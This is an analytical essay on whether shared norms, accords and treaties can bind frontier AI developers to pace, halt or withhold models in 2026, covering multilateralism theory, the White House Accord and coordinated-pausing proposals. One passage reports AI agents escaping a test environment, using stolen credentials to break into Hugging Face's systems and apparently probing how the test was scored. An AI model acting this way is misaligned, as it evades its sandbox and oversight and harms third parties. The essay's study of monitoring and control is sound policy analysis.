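# Whether multilateral norms can bind a coalition of AI developers to halt or release models

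## The developers, the decisions and the proposals of 2026

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Only a handful of companies qualify, and each decides largely for itself when to start training a model, when to use it internally and when to give outsiders access. During the second half of 2026, the heads of several of these companies said that AI was improving too quickly for safety work to keep up, and that slowing down alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage. They and others proposed common rules, first for the companies and eventually for states, including China. All of these proposals depend on rivals following a rule even when they would gain by breaking it.

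### A small group, mostly American

The American members of the group are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google, through its laboratory Google DeepMind; Meta; and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), which Elon Musk heads. The group is small because building models is expensive. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) explains that the first stage of building a model is the most expensive, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* calls the wider AI build-out the most expensive infrastructure bet in history.

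Observers disagree about how concentrated the frontier is. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, argued in September that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate it and that the others will struggle to catch up. Google's autumn releases make that less certain. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and it claims that the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. The commentator Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the lead over China is larger than Amodei says, while Axios reported American fears that Chinese models are closing the gap.

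The American companies are so closely matched that one can lose its place by stopping for a few months. Their lead over China limits how long they could all slow down together before a developer outside the arrangement overtook them.

### Where a developer can hold a model back

A new model's training begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict text from a very large body of data and gains general abilities. A developer can decline to start this stage. In November 2026, Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model until January at the earliest, although smaller research runs continued and will make up part of the lost time, as UA.News noted. Reinforcement learning comes later. The model attempts tasks such as repairing a program, an automatic grader or a person scores each attempt, and the training strengthens whatever led to a high score. A developer that halts at this stage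 still has a working but cruder model.

Outsiders most easily overlook the internal-use stage, when staff work with a new model before any customer sees it. Some of that work goes into the next model. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its own systems. Withholding a new model from such work can therefore slow the development of its successor, even if the public never hears of either. A model in internal use can also do damage outside the company, as OpenAI learned in July.

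A limited release is open only to users the developer selects, while a general release is open to anyone through an app or a paid connection. In both cases the model stays on computers the developer controls, so the developer can withdraw it. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline for several weeks in the summer of 2026 while the company complied with export controls, and then came back. OpenAI delayed the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after American officials judged its capabilities to be similar to those of Anthropic's models.

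When a developer releases a model with open weights, it publishes the model's numerical parameters. Anyone can then copy them and run the model on their own machines, and nobody can recall the copies. Not everyone who worries about this wants to ban it. Amodei warns of models that criminals or hostile governments could use for cyberattacks or biological attacks, but Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on open weights (Willison, 2026).

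Outsiders can see a release much better than a halt, which is only the absence of an event. A release has a public date and a product that rivals can try the same afternoon. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, for example, came out publicly on 9 November. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile commentary on Anthropic's delay, rightly notes that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins. The commentary is suspicious of Anthropic's motives, but even an honest developer would have this difficulty, since it cannot easily prove to a rival that no training run is under way.

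A halt also lasts only as long as the company keeps choosing it, whereas a release takes a single decision. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can undo that decision. If nine developers withhold a dangerous capability and a tenth publishes the weights of a model that has it, the restraint of the nine no longer keeps the capability from anyone.

If a developer breaks a rule on training by working in secret, its partners may not notice for months, but the developer can still switch the model off when they do. Everyone notices published weights immediately, but by then it is too late to enforce a rule against releasing them.

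### How a joint slowdown became a live proposal

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks without supervision, had broken out of a closed test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Nolan, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model found a previously unknown flaw that gave them access to the open internet, then used stolen credentials to enter the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. OpenAI at first thought the agents were after the answers to the test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later concluded in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that they had mainly been trying to work out how the test was scored. OpenAI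 described the unreleased model as a research prototype that it had never meant to release, and a norm that covered only releases would not have applied to it.

A week later, on 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". Zvi reprinted it in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the*. The employees wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down by itself. They asked only that the US government support work with other countries on the technical and institutional tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and Peter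 Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they did not want a pause.

The statement drew prominent signatories but only a small share of the companies' staff. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies. A count that Zvi reproduced put the signatories at 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's, with SpaceXAI conspicuously missing. The signatories also disagreed with one another. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported that Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and potentially more harmful than helpful, but signed because he would rather have a plan than panic. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to design the mechanisms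 voluntarily before the government stepped in. People who disagreed about whether to slow down could all ask for the means to do so, which helps explain the length of the list but limits its value as evidence of support for a slowdown. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks the danger is far greater than the wording suggests, accused the signatories of understating it.

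On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked for the slowdown itself. He gave two reasons. Since roughly the summer, he wrote, AI had been advancing drastically faster because AI was helping to build the next AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. And he feared that in six to twelve months a swarm of agents as badly aligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. He thought that earlier calls for a pause, in 2023, had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Now an extra year or two would be worth having. He proposed three steps:

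1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access, so that they can check whether the company follows the safety practices it claims to follow, and can report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately, without waiting for the others.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because competition law stands in the way.
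3. The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei ranked possible global agreements by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as helping to make biological weapons, would be the most feasible. Testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. He considered a full global pause unlikely because it would be extremely difficult to verify, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

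Amodei said that the second step can slow development only so far, because Chinese projects would pull ahead if the democracies slowed down by more than their lead. He put that lead at six to twelve months, which is less than the year or two he hoped to gain. Coordination among American companies therefore cannot gain him all the time he wants unless China joins in or the lead grows. He wants to increase the lead through tighter controls on exports of advanced chips and stronger protection against the theft of models.

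Other AI executives expressed support within hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Musk posted "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at half past twelve. That evening, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed working through. Altman also promised that OpenAI would bring in outside evaluators. The article names no supporters from Meta. Three days later, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's own decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

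Governments were less receptive. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly, as Alberto recounted. Some American critics distrusted the plan's proponents. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that a commercial race was producing bad results but asked why the industry should police itself. He noted that Amodei's company was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise the plan would look like a bid for regulation that favoured them.

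The proposals grew more specific on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined principles for American legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* for evolving limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people.

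### Pacing, pausing and prohibition

Pacing means slowing the growth of capability without stopping it. Amodei said it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". A pause halts frontier development for a limited time or until some condition holds. A prohibition bans a whole kind of system. In October 2025, a group of scientists, celebrities, policymakers and faith leaders called for a ban on developing superintelligence, a hypothetical AI more intelligent than all of humanity, until it is reliably safe and controllable (Nolan, 2025, *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*). Senator Bernie Sanders has pushed to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal.

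These categories overlap in practice. Anthropic postponed a training run, halting one stage of work as a way of pacing development. A ban "until it is safe" closely resembles a long pause with a demanding exit condition, the test that ends a halt. It is more useful to distinguish them by who has to make the case. Pacing lets work continue unless somebody justifies each delay, while a prohibition stops work until somebody shows that it is safe to resume.

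A shared norm could answer only one of Amodei's three objections to a pause. In the November essay he called stopping "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, because the benefits are great, and because he believes companies can build it safely. A norm that truly bound China would remove the first objection, the only one that depends on what other parties do. Zvi has therefore pressed him to say whether he would want a pause that included every relevant party. The question is fair to ask any developer, because some who say they cannot stop alone may lack only assurance about their rivals, while others would prefer to continue regardless.

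The question is whether a norm shared by several developers and states can change what one developer does when it would rather continue. A company that halts because its own staff are alarmed would have halted without any norm, so the pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic each chose in the autumn of 2026 are weak evidence either way. OpenAI complained that it was making such decisions without knowing whether other developers held themselves to comparable standards. The hard case is a developer that has finished a model, believes it is safe, knows that a rival is a few weeks behind, and belongs to a group whose rules require it to wait.

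## What makes a norm multilateral and what makes it binding

Whether a norm is multilateral depends on the terms its members share. It is binding if it changes what they do. A developer told to delay a finished model can object on either point. It may suspect that the rule is a bargain that suits somebody else, or it may accept the rule as fair and still ask what will happen if it releases the model anyway. Most of the theory on both points concerns states, so parts of it need adjusting before they fit companies.

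### Ruggie's definition

The political scientist John Ruggie thought that countries in a multilateral arrangement must share a common rule, though diplomats often use the term for any arrangement among three or more countries. In *Multilateralism* (1992), he used the trade policy of Nazi Germany to show how many countries can take part without such a rule. Germany had agreements with many trading partners, but it bargained with each one separately over which goods to exchange, in what quantities and at what price. Under the trade rules that Western countries set up after the war, a member that lowered a tariff for one member generally had to lower it for all.

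For Ruggie, an arrangement among three or more states is multilateral when it rests on generalized principles of conduct. These principles set out how members should act in a class of situations, regardless of who is involved or what would suit a member at the time. He expected such arrangements to have two other features. The first is indivisibility, which means that members treat the matter as a single whole, so what happens to one concerns all. The second is diffuse reciprocity, a term he took from Robert Keohane, which means that members expect their gains to roughly even out over time and do not demand an equal return on every exchange.

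His clearest example is collective security. Each member promises to act against aggression towards any other member, even if the aggressor is a friend and the victim is a country it cares little about. Five states that rely on bilateral alliances instead form ten pairs, and each pair can strike a different deal or none. If one state attacks another, each of the remaining three owes the victim only what their own deal requires, which may be nothing. Under collective security, all three have the same duty to the victim, because the members have agreed in advance to treat peace as indivisible.

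The League of Nations rested on this principle, and its record shows that a norm can be multilateral without being binding. When Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, the League imposed sanctions but left out oil, which Italy needed for the war. The rule was general in Ruggie's sense, but Britain and France, the two members that mattered most, put their particular interest in keeping Italy on their side against Germany ahead of it.

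### A pact of four American developers

Suppose that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta agreed that none of them would release a model with a certain dangerous capability until an outside evaluator had tested its safeguards. Read literally, Ruggie's definition would exclude this pact because the companies are not states. If the definition is extended to companies, the pact meets the requirement of generalized principles because it covers a class of models and makes no exception for any of the four.

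American developers' existing testing arrangements look quite different. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, has agreements with AI companies that let it evaluate models before public release, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes. Each agreement is between the government and one company, so Google owes OpenAI nothing under them, and if one company let its agreement lapse, its rivals would have no promise to enforce.

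General wording can also hide one party's interest. A ban on training any model stronger than the best one that now exists applies to all four companies in the same words, but it freezes their ranking. The leader would welcome that, while the company in fourth place would reasonably call the rule a bargain in the leader's favour.

Indivisibility fits AI quite well. The July attack hit Hugging Face, which had no part in OpenAI's test, and one developer can undo the others' restraint by releasing open weights. Governments have begun to talk in similar terms. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), a diplomatic statement of 10 November, states that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. For a pact to be indivisible in Ruggie's sense, though, its members would have to treat a breach by one as a concern of all, and rival companies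 do not usually give one another standing to object.

Diffuse reciprocity is much harder to get. Anthropic would have to lose three months this winter in the expectation that Google or OpenAI will lose three months some other time. That is reasonable if the companies expect to compete for decades, but much less reasonable if they expect automated AI research to settle the race within a year or two, because there may be no later chance to return the favour. So the belief that makes a slowdown seem urgent also weakens the patience that a multilateral norm depends on. The members could all wait at the same time, so that nobody has to trust the others to wait later, but the pact would then need much better verification.

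A four-company pact could therefore be multilateral among its members and still look like an alliance to outsiders. NATO's members, for example, promise to treat an attack on one as an attack on all, but they do not extend that promise to anyone else. Chinese developers would have no more reason to feel bound by an American pact than non-members have to feel bound by NATO's, and they could fairly suspect that the American pact was directed at them.

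### Norms, habits, contracts, treaties and statutes

Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998) defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. A norm of pacing would be a standard for responsible frontier developers, so a company that did not care about being one could ignore it.

If all the frontier developers ran an outside safety test before every release, but only because it was convenient, the practice would be a habit. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished rules from habits by noting that people who share a rule criticise those who depart from it and regard the criticism as justified. The test would therefore be a norm if, when one developer skipped it, its rivals objected rather than merely noticing, and the developer felt that it had to explain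 itself.

A contract is an exchange of promises that a court can enforce between the parties who made it. If two developers signed one to test each other's models, a third developer would have no obligations under it. Contracts among competitors to delay products can also raise problems under competition law. A treaty is an agreement between states under international law. States might use one to promise each other that developers on their territory will test models before release. A statute is a rule that a legislature imposes on everyone in its jurisdiction, including companies that opposed it and start-ups founded after it passed.

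Only a statute can bind a developer without its agreement. The other forms all depend on someone's consent, and a company that expects to gain from racing has a good reason to refuse.

### How a norm spreads

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a norm into three stages. In the first, norm entrepreneurs, people who want to change what counts as proper conduct, try to persuade others, often out of conviction and at some personal sacrifice. If they win over enough states, the norm reaches a tipping point. A cascade follows, in which governments adopt the norm largely because others have and because they want to be respectable. In the last stage, internalisation, people follow the norm without arguing about it, as most governments now do with votes for women. Many norms never reach the tipping point. Finnemore and Sikkink found that it rarely comes before about a third of states have adopted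 the norm, and that some states matter more than others because the norm cannot achieve its aim without them.

By this account, the summer of 2026 belonged to the first stage, with many entrepreneurs promoting norms at once. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed proposals within five weeks of one another, all favouring regulation of frontier AI. Other entrepreneurs wanted a different norm. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that on 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, rallied Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI behind a letter supporting open weights. Three days later Anthropic's Amodei called for mandatory safety testing, and on 28 July Meta's Zuckerberg presented widely available AI as a safeguard against control by a few companies and governments. The employees' statement on pacing came out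 the same day. OpenAI backed Huang's letter, while its chief scientist signed the employees' statement. The two texts do not strictly contradict each other, so people at one company could support both norms without yet having to choose.

The norm of letting outsiders check a developer's safety practices has since spread quickly. Within three weeks of Anthropic's commitment in September, six companies and the President had endorsed some version of it. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, reported that officials had distrusted the best-qualified evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slower AI development. She noted that the shift came as the November elections approached, and cited a poll in which more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who backed stricter limits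 on AI. This is how governments behave in a norm cascade, when they endorse a norm because they want approval, whether or not anybody has persuaded them of its merits.

A norm of halting is still at the persuasion stage, and the idea of a tipping point may not apply to it. A developer that refuses to halt can undo much of what the others gain by halting, whereas a country that refused women the vote did not take it away from women elsewhere. When there are only five or six frontier developers, nearly every one is essential to the norm, so persuading a third of them achieves little.

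### Four ways of binding

A company may comply with a norm only because it already wanted to do what the norm requires, so evidence that the norm binds has to come from cases where the company had reason to break it. The evidence to look for depends on what makes the norm binding.

Legal duty is the easiest form of binding to recognise. A court or agency can punish a breach, so a company obeys even an order it dislikes. Its conduct changes when the order takes effect and often changes back when the order ends. The export controls that took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline in June 2026 worked this way. Both models were finished and Anthropic wanted to sell them, but Fortune (2026) reported that they returned only after the government had worked with the company on their security. The government applied the controls to a single company, however, so the clearest case of binding that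 year was not multilateral.

Self-interest binds a company to a rule when the company is better off following it as long as the others do. Such a company complies even when nobody is watching, but stops soon after its rivals do. Political scientists call an agreement that lasts on this basis self-enforcing. Outsiders can't easily distinguish such an agreement from companies coincidentally behaving alike until one company breaks the rule and the others have to decide whether to keep following it.

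Reputation and professional expectations bind a developer through the opinions of its customers, investors, staff and other companies. A company bound in this way behaves better where people can see it, and when it breaks a rule, it makes excuses rather than denying that the rule exists. The public can judge a release far more easily than a halt, so reputation should restrain releases more than it restrains secret training. But a developer's engineers know whether a training run has started, so if enough of them thought it disgraceful to break a shared halt, their disapproval could help restrain secret training too.

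None of this works unless outsiders know the rule. In August the White House went through a framework for evaluating models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, and then declined to publish it. Fortune reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules". His objection applies especially to reputation, because outsiders cannot shame a company for breaking a rule they have not read.

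A company can also bind itself, through its charter or a board with the power to overrule its managers. Evidence that a board can bind the company would be a case in which it stopped something the managers wanted and the decision stood. Making such a decision stand can be difficult. In November 2023 OpenAI's board removed Altman as chief executive, as it had the legal right to do. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and within five days he was back and most of the directors who had voted against him were off the board. That dispute was not about halting a model, but a board that ordered a halt could face the same revolt. A company can also change its own rules more easily than rules set by others, unless its charter makes that difficult.

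### How a treaty reaches a company

Governments, not frontier developers, sign treaties. If the United States and China agreed by treaty to limit training runs, neither OpenAI nor the Chinese developer DeepSeek would be a party. Each government would owe the other a duty to control the companies on its territory, and would have to do so through its own law.

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows the steps by which a treaty comes to bind private companies. States that join it promise to forbid private persons and companies on their territory from doing what the treaty bans, and to admit international inspectors to certain chemical plants. The United States joined in April 1997, but American chemical manufacturers had no duty to admit inspectors until October 1998, when Congress passed a law to carry out the treaty. Agencies then needed time to write the detailed rules, and inspections of private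 American plants began only in 2000.

Countries differ in how they give treaties force in domestic law. In Britain, a treaty does not change anyone's legal duties until Parliament passes an act. American courts apply some treaties directly, but only because the US Constitution makes treaties part of American law. A treaty on halting models could therefore fail after signature because a legislature did not pass the necessary law or an agency did not enforce it, even if no company misbehaved. The treaty also would not apply to a developer in a country that had not joined.

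### Obligation, precision and delegation

"Binding" and "voluntary" are crude labels for the many arrangements between a handshake and a criminal law. In *The Concept of Legalization* (2000), Abbott, Keohane, Moravcsik and colleagues proposed three measures, each a matter of degree:

- **Obligation** is how far a rule legally commits those who accept it. At the low end the parties expressly say that they are creating no legal duty.
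- **Precision** is how clearly the rule defines what it requires, allows or forbids. "Act responsibly" is low, and a numerical limit with a method of measurement is high.
- **Delegation** is how much authority the parties give to others to interpret the rule, apply it and settle disputes about it. Negotiation among the parties themselves is low, and a court whose rulings they must follow is high.

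These measures can vary independently. The arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union were legally binding and very precise, but no court had authority over the two governments. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which European and North American states made promises on borders, security and human rights, was fairly precise but deliberately created no legal duty.

The measures capture legal force better than influence. No court could enforce the Helsinki promises, but dissidents in the Soviet bloc used them for years to embarrass their governments. An arrangement that scores low may therefore still bind a company through its reputation, but if the company stops caring about its reputation, there is no legal way to enforce the arrangement.

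### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed an accord on AI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* gives its full title as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Huang of Nvidia, which mainly sells the chips that the others use. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended but did not sign. Microsoft and Amazon had both joined the White House's 2023 *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*.

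The text takes up one page, plus a page of signatures. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces its main clauses. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models is to have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls must also keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
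2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and sees that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor, and ensures that the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. According to the text, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

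On 3 December, officials met the six companies again and set dates, which CNA listed from a White House statement. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team and hire its external auditor. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes a further requirement that the companies produce "a roadmap and timeline" for their technical controls by the end of December. They have no date so far for carrying out that plan. It is also odd that each company is to hire its auditor a month before the minimum standards are due.

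**Obligation is low.** The Accord carries no legal weight, as Eastland reported, although Trump called it "morally binding". She also noted that it says companies "should" adopt the four layers. Another sentence is stronger, describing the companies as "committed to doing this" whether or not anyone requires it. The 3 December dates make a broken promise easier to notice but add no penalty. A legal duty would most likely arise indirectly, through American consumer-protection law, which forbids companies to deceive their customers. A company that advertised an independent audit it had never commissioned could face a deception claim, but one that openly dropped the audit probably would not.

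**Precision is low, though rising slightly.** The most specific clause, on models that hack into other systems, follows incidents that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had disclosed, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* points out. Elsewhere the text uses words such as "robust" and "independent" without defining them. The Accord establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The auditor assesses whether controls operate "as intended", and the company decides what it intends. A developer with modest controls that worked as designed could therefore pass, while one with ambitious controls that sometimes failed could not. The Accord sets dates in December but barely specifies what developers should do by then, unless the minimum standards turn out to be both common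 and public.

**Delegation is also low.** The outside auditor can only assess a company and report to a committee of that company's own board. Nobody outside the company rules on what the Accord means or whether a signatory has broken it. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, applies a stricter test of accountability, taken from the political scientist Mark Bovens, which requires that some competent body be able to see what the company does, demand a justification and impose consequences. He rates the American regulator of medical devices as strong on this test, partly because it can order recalls and withdraw permission to sell. The Accord provides some of the information and perhaps some of the justification, but it gives no outsider the power to impose consequences.

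The Accord also does not require companies to halt or withhold any model. Its clauses cover monitoring during training, so they apply to models that the public never sees, such as the unreleased one in the Hugging Face attack. But they contain no capability threshold, no finding that would require a halt, no approval before release and no exit condition. A board committee could decide to stop a training run to fix a problem, but it could have done so before the Accord existed. A signatory could meet every deadline and still release every model on schedule. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the day's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The Accord is weaker on release than its 2023 predecessor, in which companies promised internal and external security testing before releasing their systems. Crowell & Moring's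 *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains that a separate presidential order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release.

The Accord is only partly multilateral by Ruggie's tests. It has general principles, because the same four layers apply to all six companies. But its opening premise, that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", nearly contradicts indivisibility, because each signatory looks after its own models and none undertakes to act if another fails. Diffuse reciprocity hardly arises, because no company makes a concession that a rival would have to reciprocate.

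The commitments go little further than what frontier developers had already promised, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*, but the regular meetings could matter if they give rivals a lawful place to discuss safety. A norm of halting would need agreed standards and auditors with access to training, and the Accord could produce both. Zuckerberg called the Accord a starting point for industry-wide standards. Whether it becomes one will depend on what the companies write into the minimum standards due in January, and the Accord doesn't require them to include conditions for halting.

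### Four arrangements compared

The Accord is also weaker on halting than the Seoul commitments of 2024, in which companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had chosen themselves. The EU AI Act, by contrast, is a statute with a public enforcer. The Manchester Compact is still a proposal, so most of its scores depend on the text its parties eventually adopt. These scores are judgements, and as Rost warns about his own ratings, another analyst could reasonably place a borderline case differently.

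| Arrangement | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Low: voluntary promises | Low to medium: a clear promise to stop, but each company sets its own threshold | Low: no outside body rules on a breach |
| White House Accord (2026) | Low: "morally binding" only | Low: dates, but no common test | Low: auditors report to the company's own board |
| Manchester Compact (proposed) | None yet | Open until the parties adopt a text | Open until the parties adopt a text |
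| EU AI Act (2024) | High: law, backed by fines | Medium: a numerical trigger for extra duties, but broadly worded duties | High: the European Commission enforces it and courts can review its decisions |

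## Agreement on the causes and the purpose of a halt

A coalition that wanted to add a halt to the White House Accord would have to agree on what would cause a halt, meaning the finding or event that obliges members to stop. It would also have to agree on the halt's purpose, which determines when members can resume. A group can agree on one without agreeing on the other.

Developers and researchers have proposed four main kinds of cause for a halt: a failed test, a capability threshold, the completion of a new model, and an incident. Which companies would stop, and when, depends on the cause chosen.

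### A failed test

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, worked out in 2023 how a dangerous discovery at one company could stop all of them. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws in software or helping to develop biological weapons. A model fails if it turns out to have such a capability to a sufficiently dangerous degree.
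2. The developer of a model that fails stops training and deploying it. It also stops work on similar models, restricts access to any that it has already released, and withholds related research.
3. The developer, an auditor or a regulator notifies the other developers, who do the same with their own similar models.
4. The first developer contains the model, finds out why it failed, tries to make it safer and adds controls on its use.
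5. Developers resume only when they reach a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the danger threshold that started the pause.

Unlike a general moratorium, this scheme takes effect only when a model fails, and it does so each time one fails. It is also the most multilateral of the four proposals in Ruggie's sense, because members treat a dangerous finding at one company as a reason for all of them to stop.

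In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But this is easy to agree with while "sufficiently" is undefined, and Alaga and Schuett leave the danger threshold open. They also don't settle what makes two models similar, so whoever rules on similarity decides how far a halt spreads. If an Anthropic model failed a biology test, for example, Google could reply that its own model had a different design and different training data.

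Somebody also has to decide when work can resume. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, in which the decision belongs to each developer, to the developers collectively, to a single auditor that they all hire, or to a regulator. They find the single auditor especially promising, since one organisation would apply the same tests and thresholds to everyone. If each company hired its own auditor, a company that had fallen behind might welcome a failed test because the halt would give it a chance to catch up. A collective vote among rivals could raise problems under competition law. Alaga and Schuett expect that if each developer decided alone, the others would want to resume before the developer whose model had failed.

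### A capability threshold

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which extra safeguards are required. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general rule that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays its work if they aren't ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to ensure that consumers couldn't easily get that guidance. Many developers have adopted rules of this kind for themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting deployment and development among the features that recur in their frameworks.

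Under such a rule, a developer that prepares its safeguards in time never has to stop. One developer's lack of safeguards does not require its rivals to stop, whereas under coordinated pausing, one developer's failed test would halt its rivals too.

OpenAI wants the industry to share its thresholds. Its *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that developers might agree to limit the growth of capability to a certain rate per year. Altman and Brockman's essay of 30 November 2026 instead proposed two principles. The first is that there should be limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, which can rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The second is that a developer should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards to pass each threshold.

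For the first threshold, OpenAI wants the test to focus on monitorability, which is how well people can tell what a model is doing and whether it is misbehaving. One way to monitor a model is to read its chain of thought, the working it writes out before answering. Altman and Brockman chose this test because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that they did not say where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance or what would follow a breach. For now, the test only outlines a cause for halting, so a developer could endorse it without knowing whether it would ever have to stop.

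### Perplexity as a yardstick

The company proposes measuring capability with perplexity, together with other evaluations. A language model handles text in small pieces called tokens, often parts of words, and estimates how likely each possible next token is. Perplexity measures how good these estimates are on text the developer kept out of training.

Suppose a test passage has three tokens, and a model gave the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64. The cube root of 1/64 is 1/4, which is the model's average probability per token, and the perplexity is 1 divided by that, or 4. The model was about as unsure as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect predictor would have 1.

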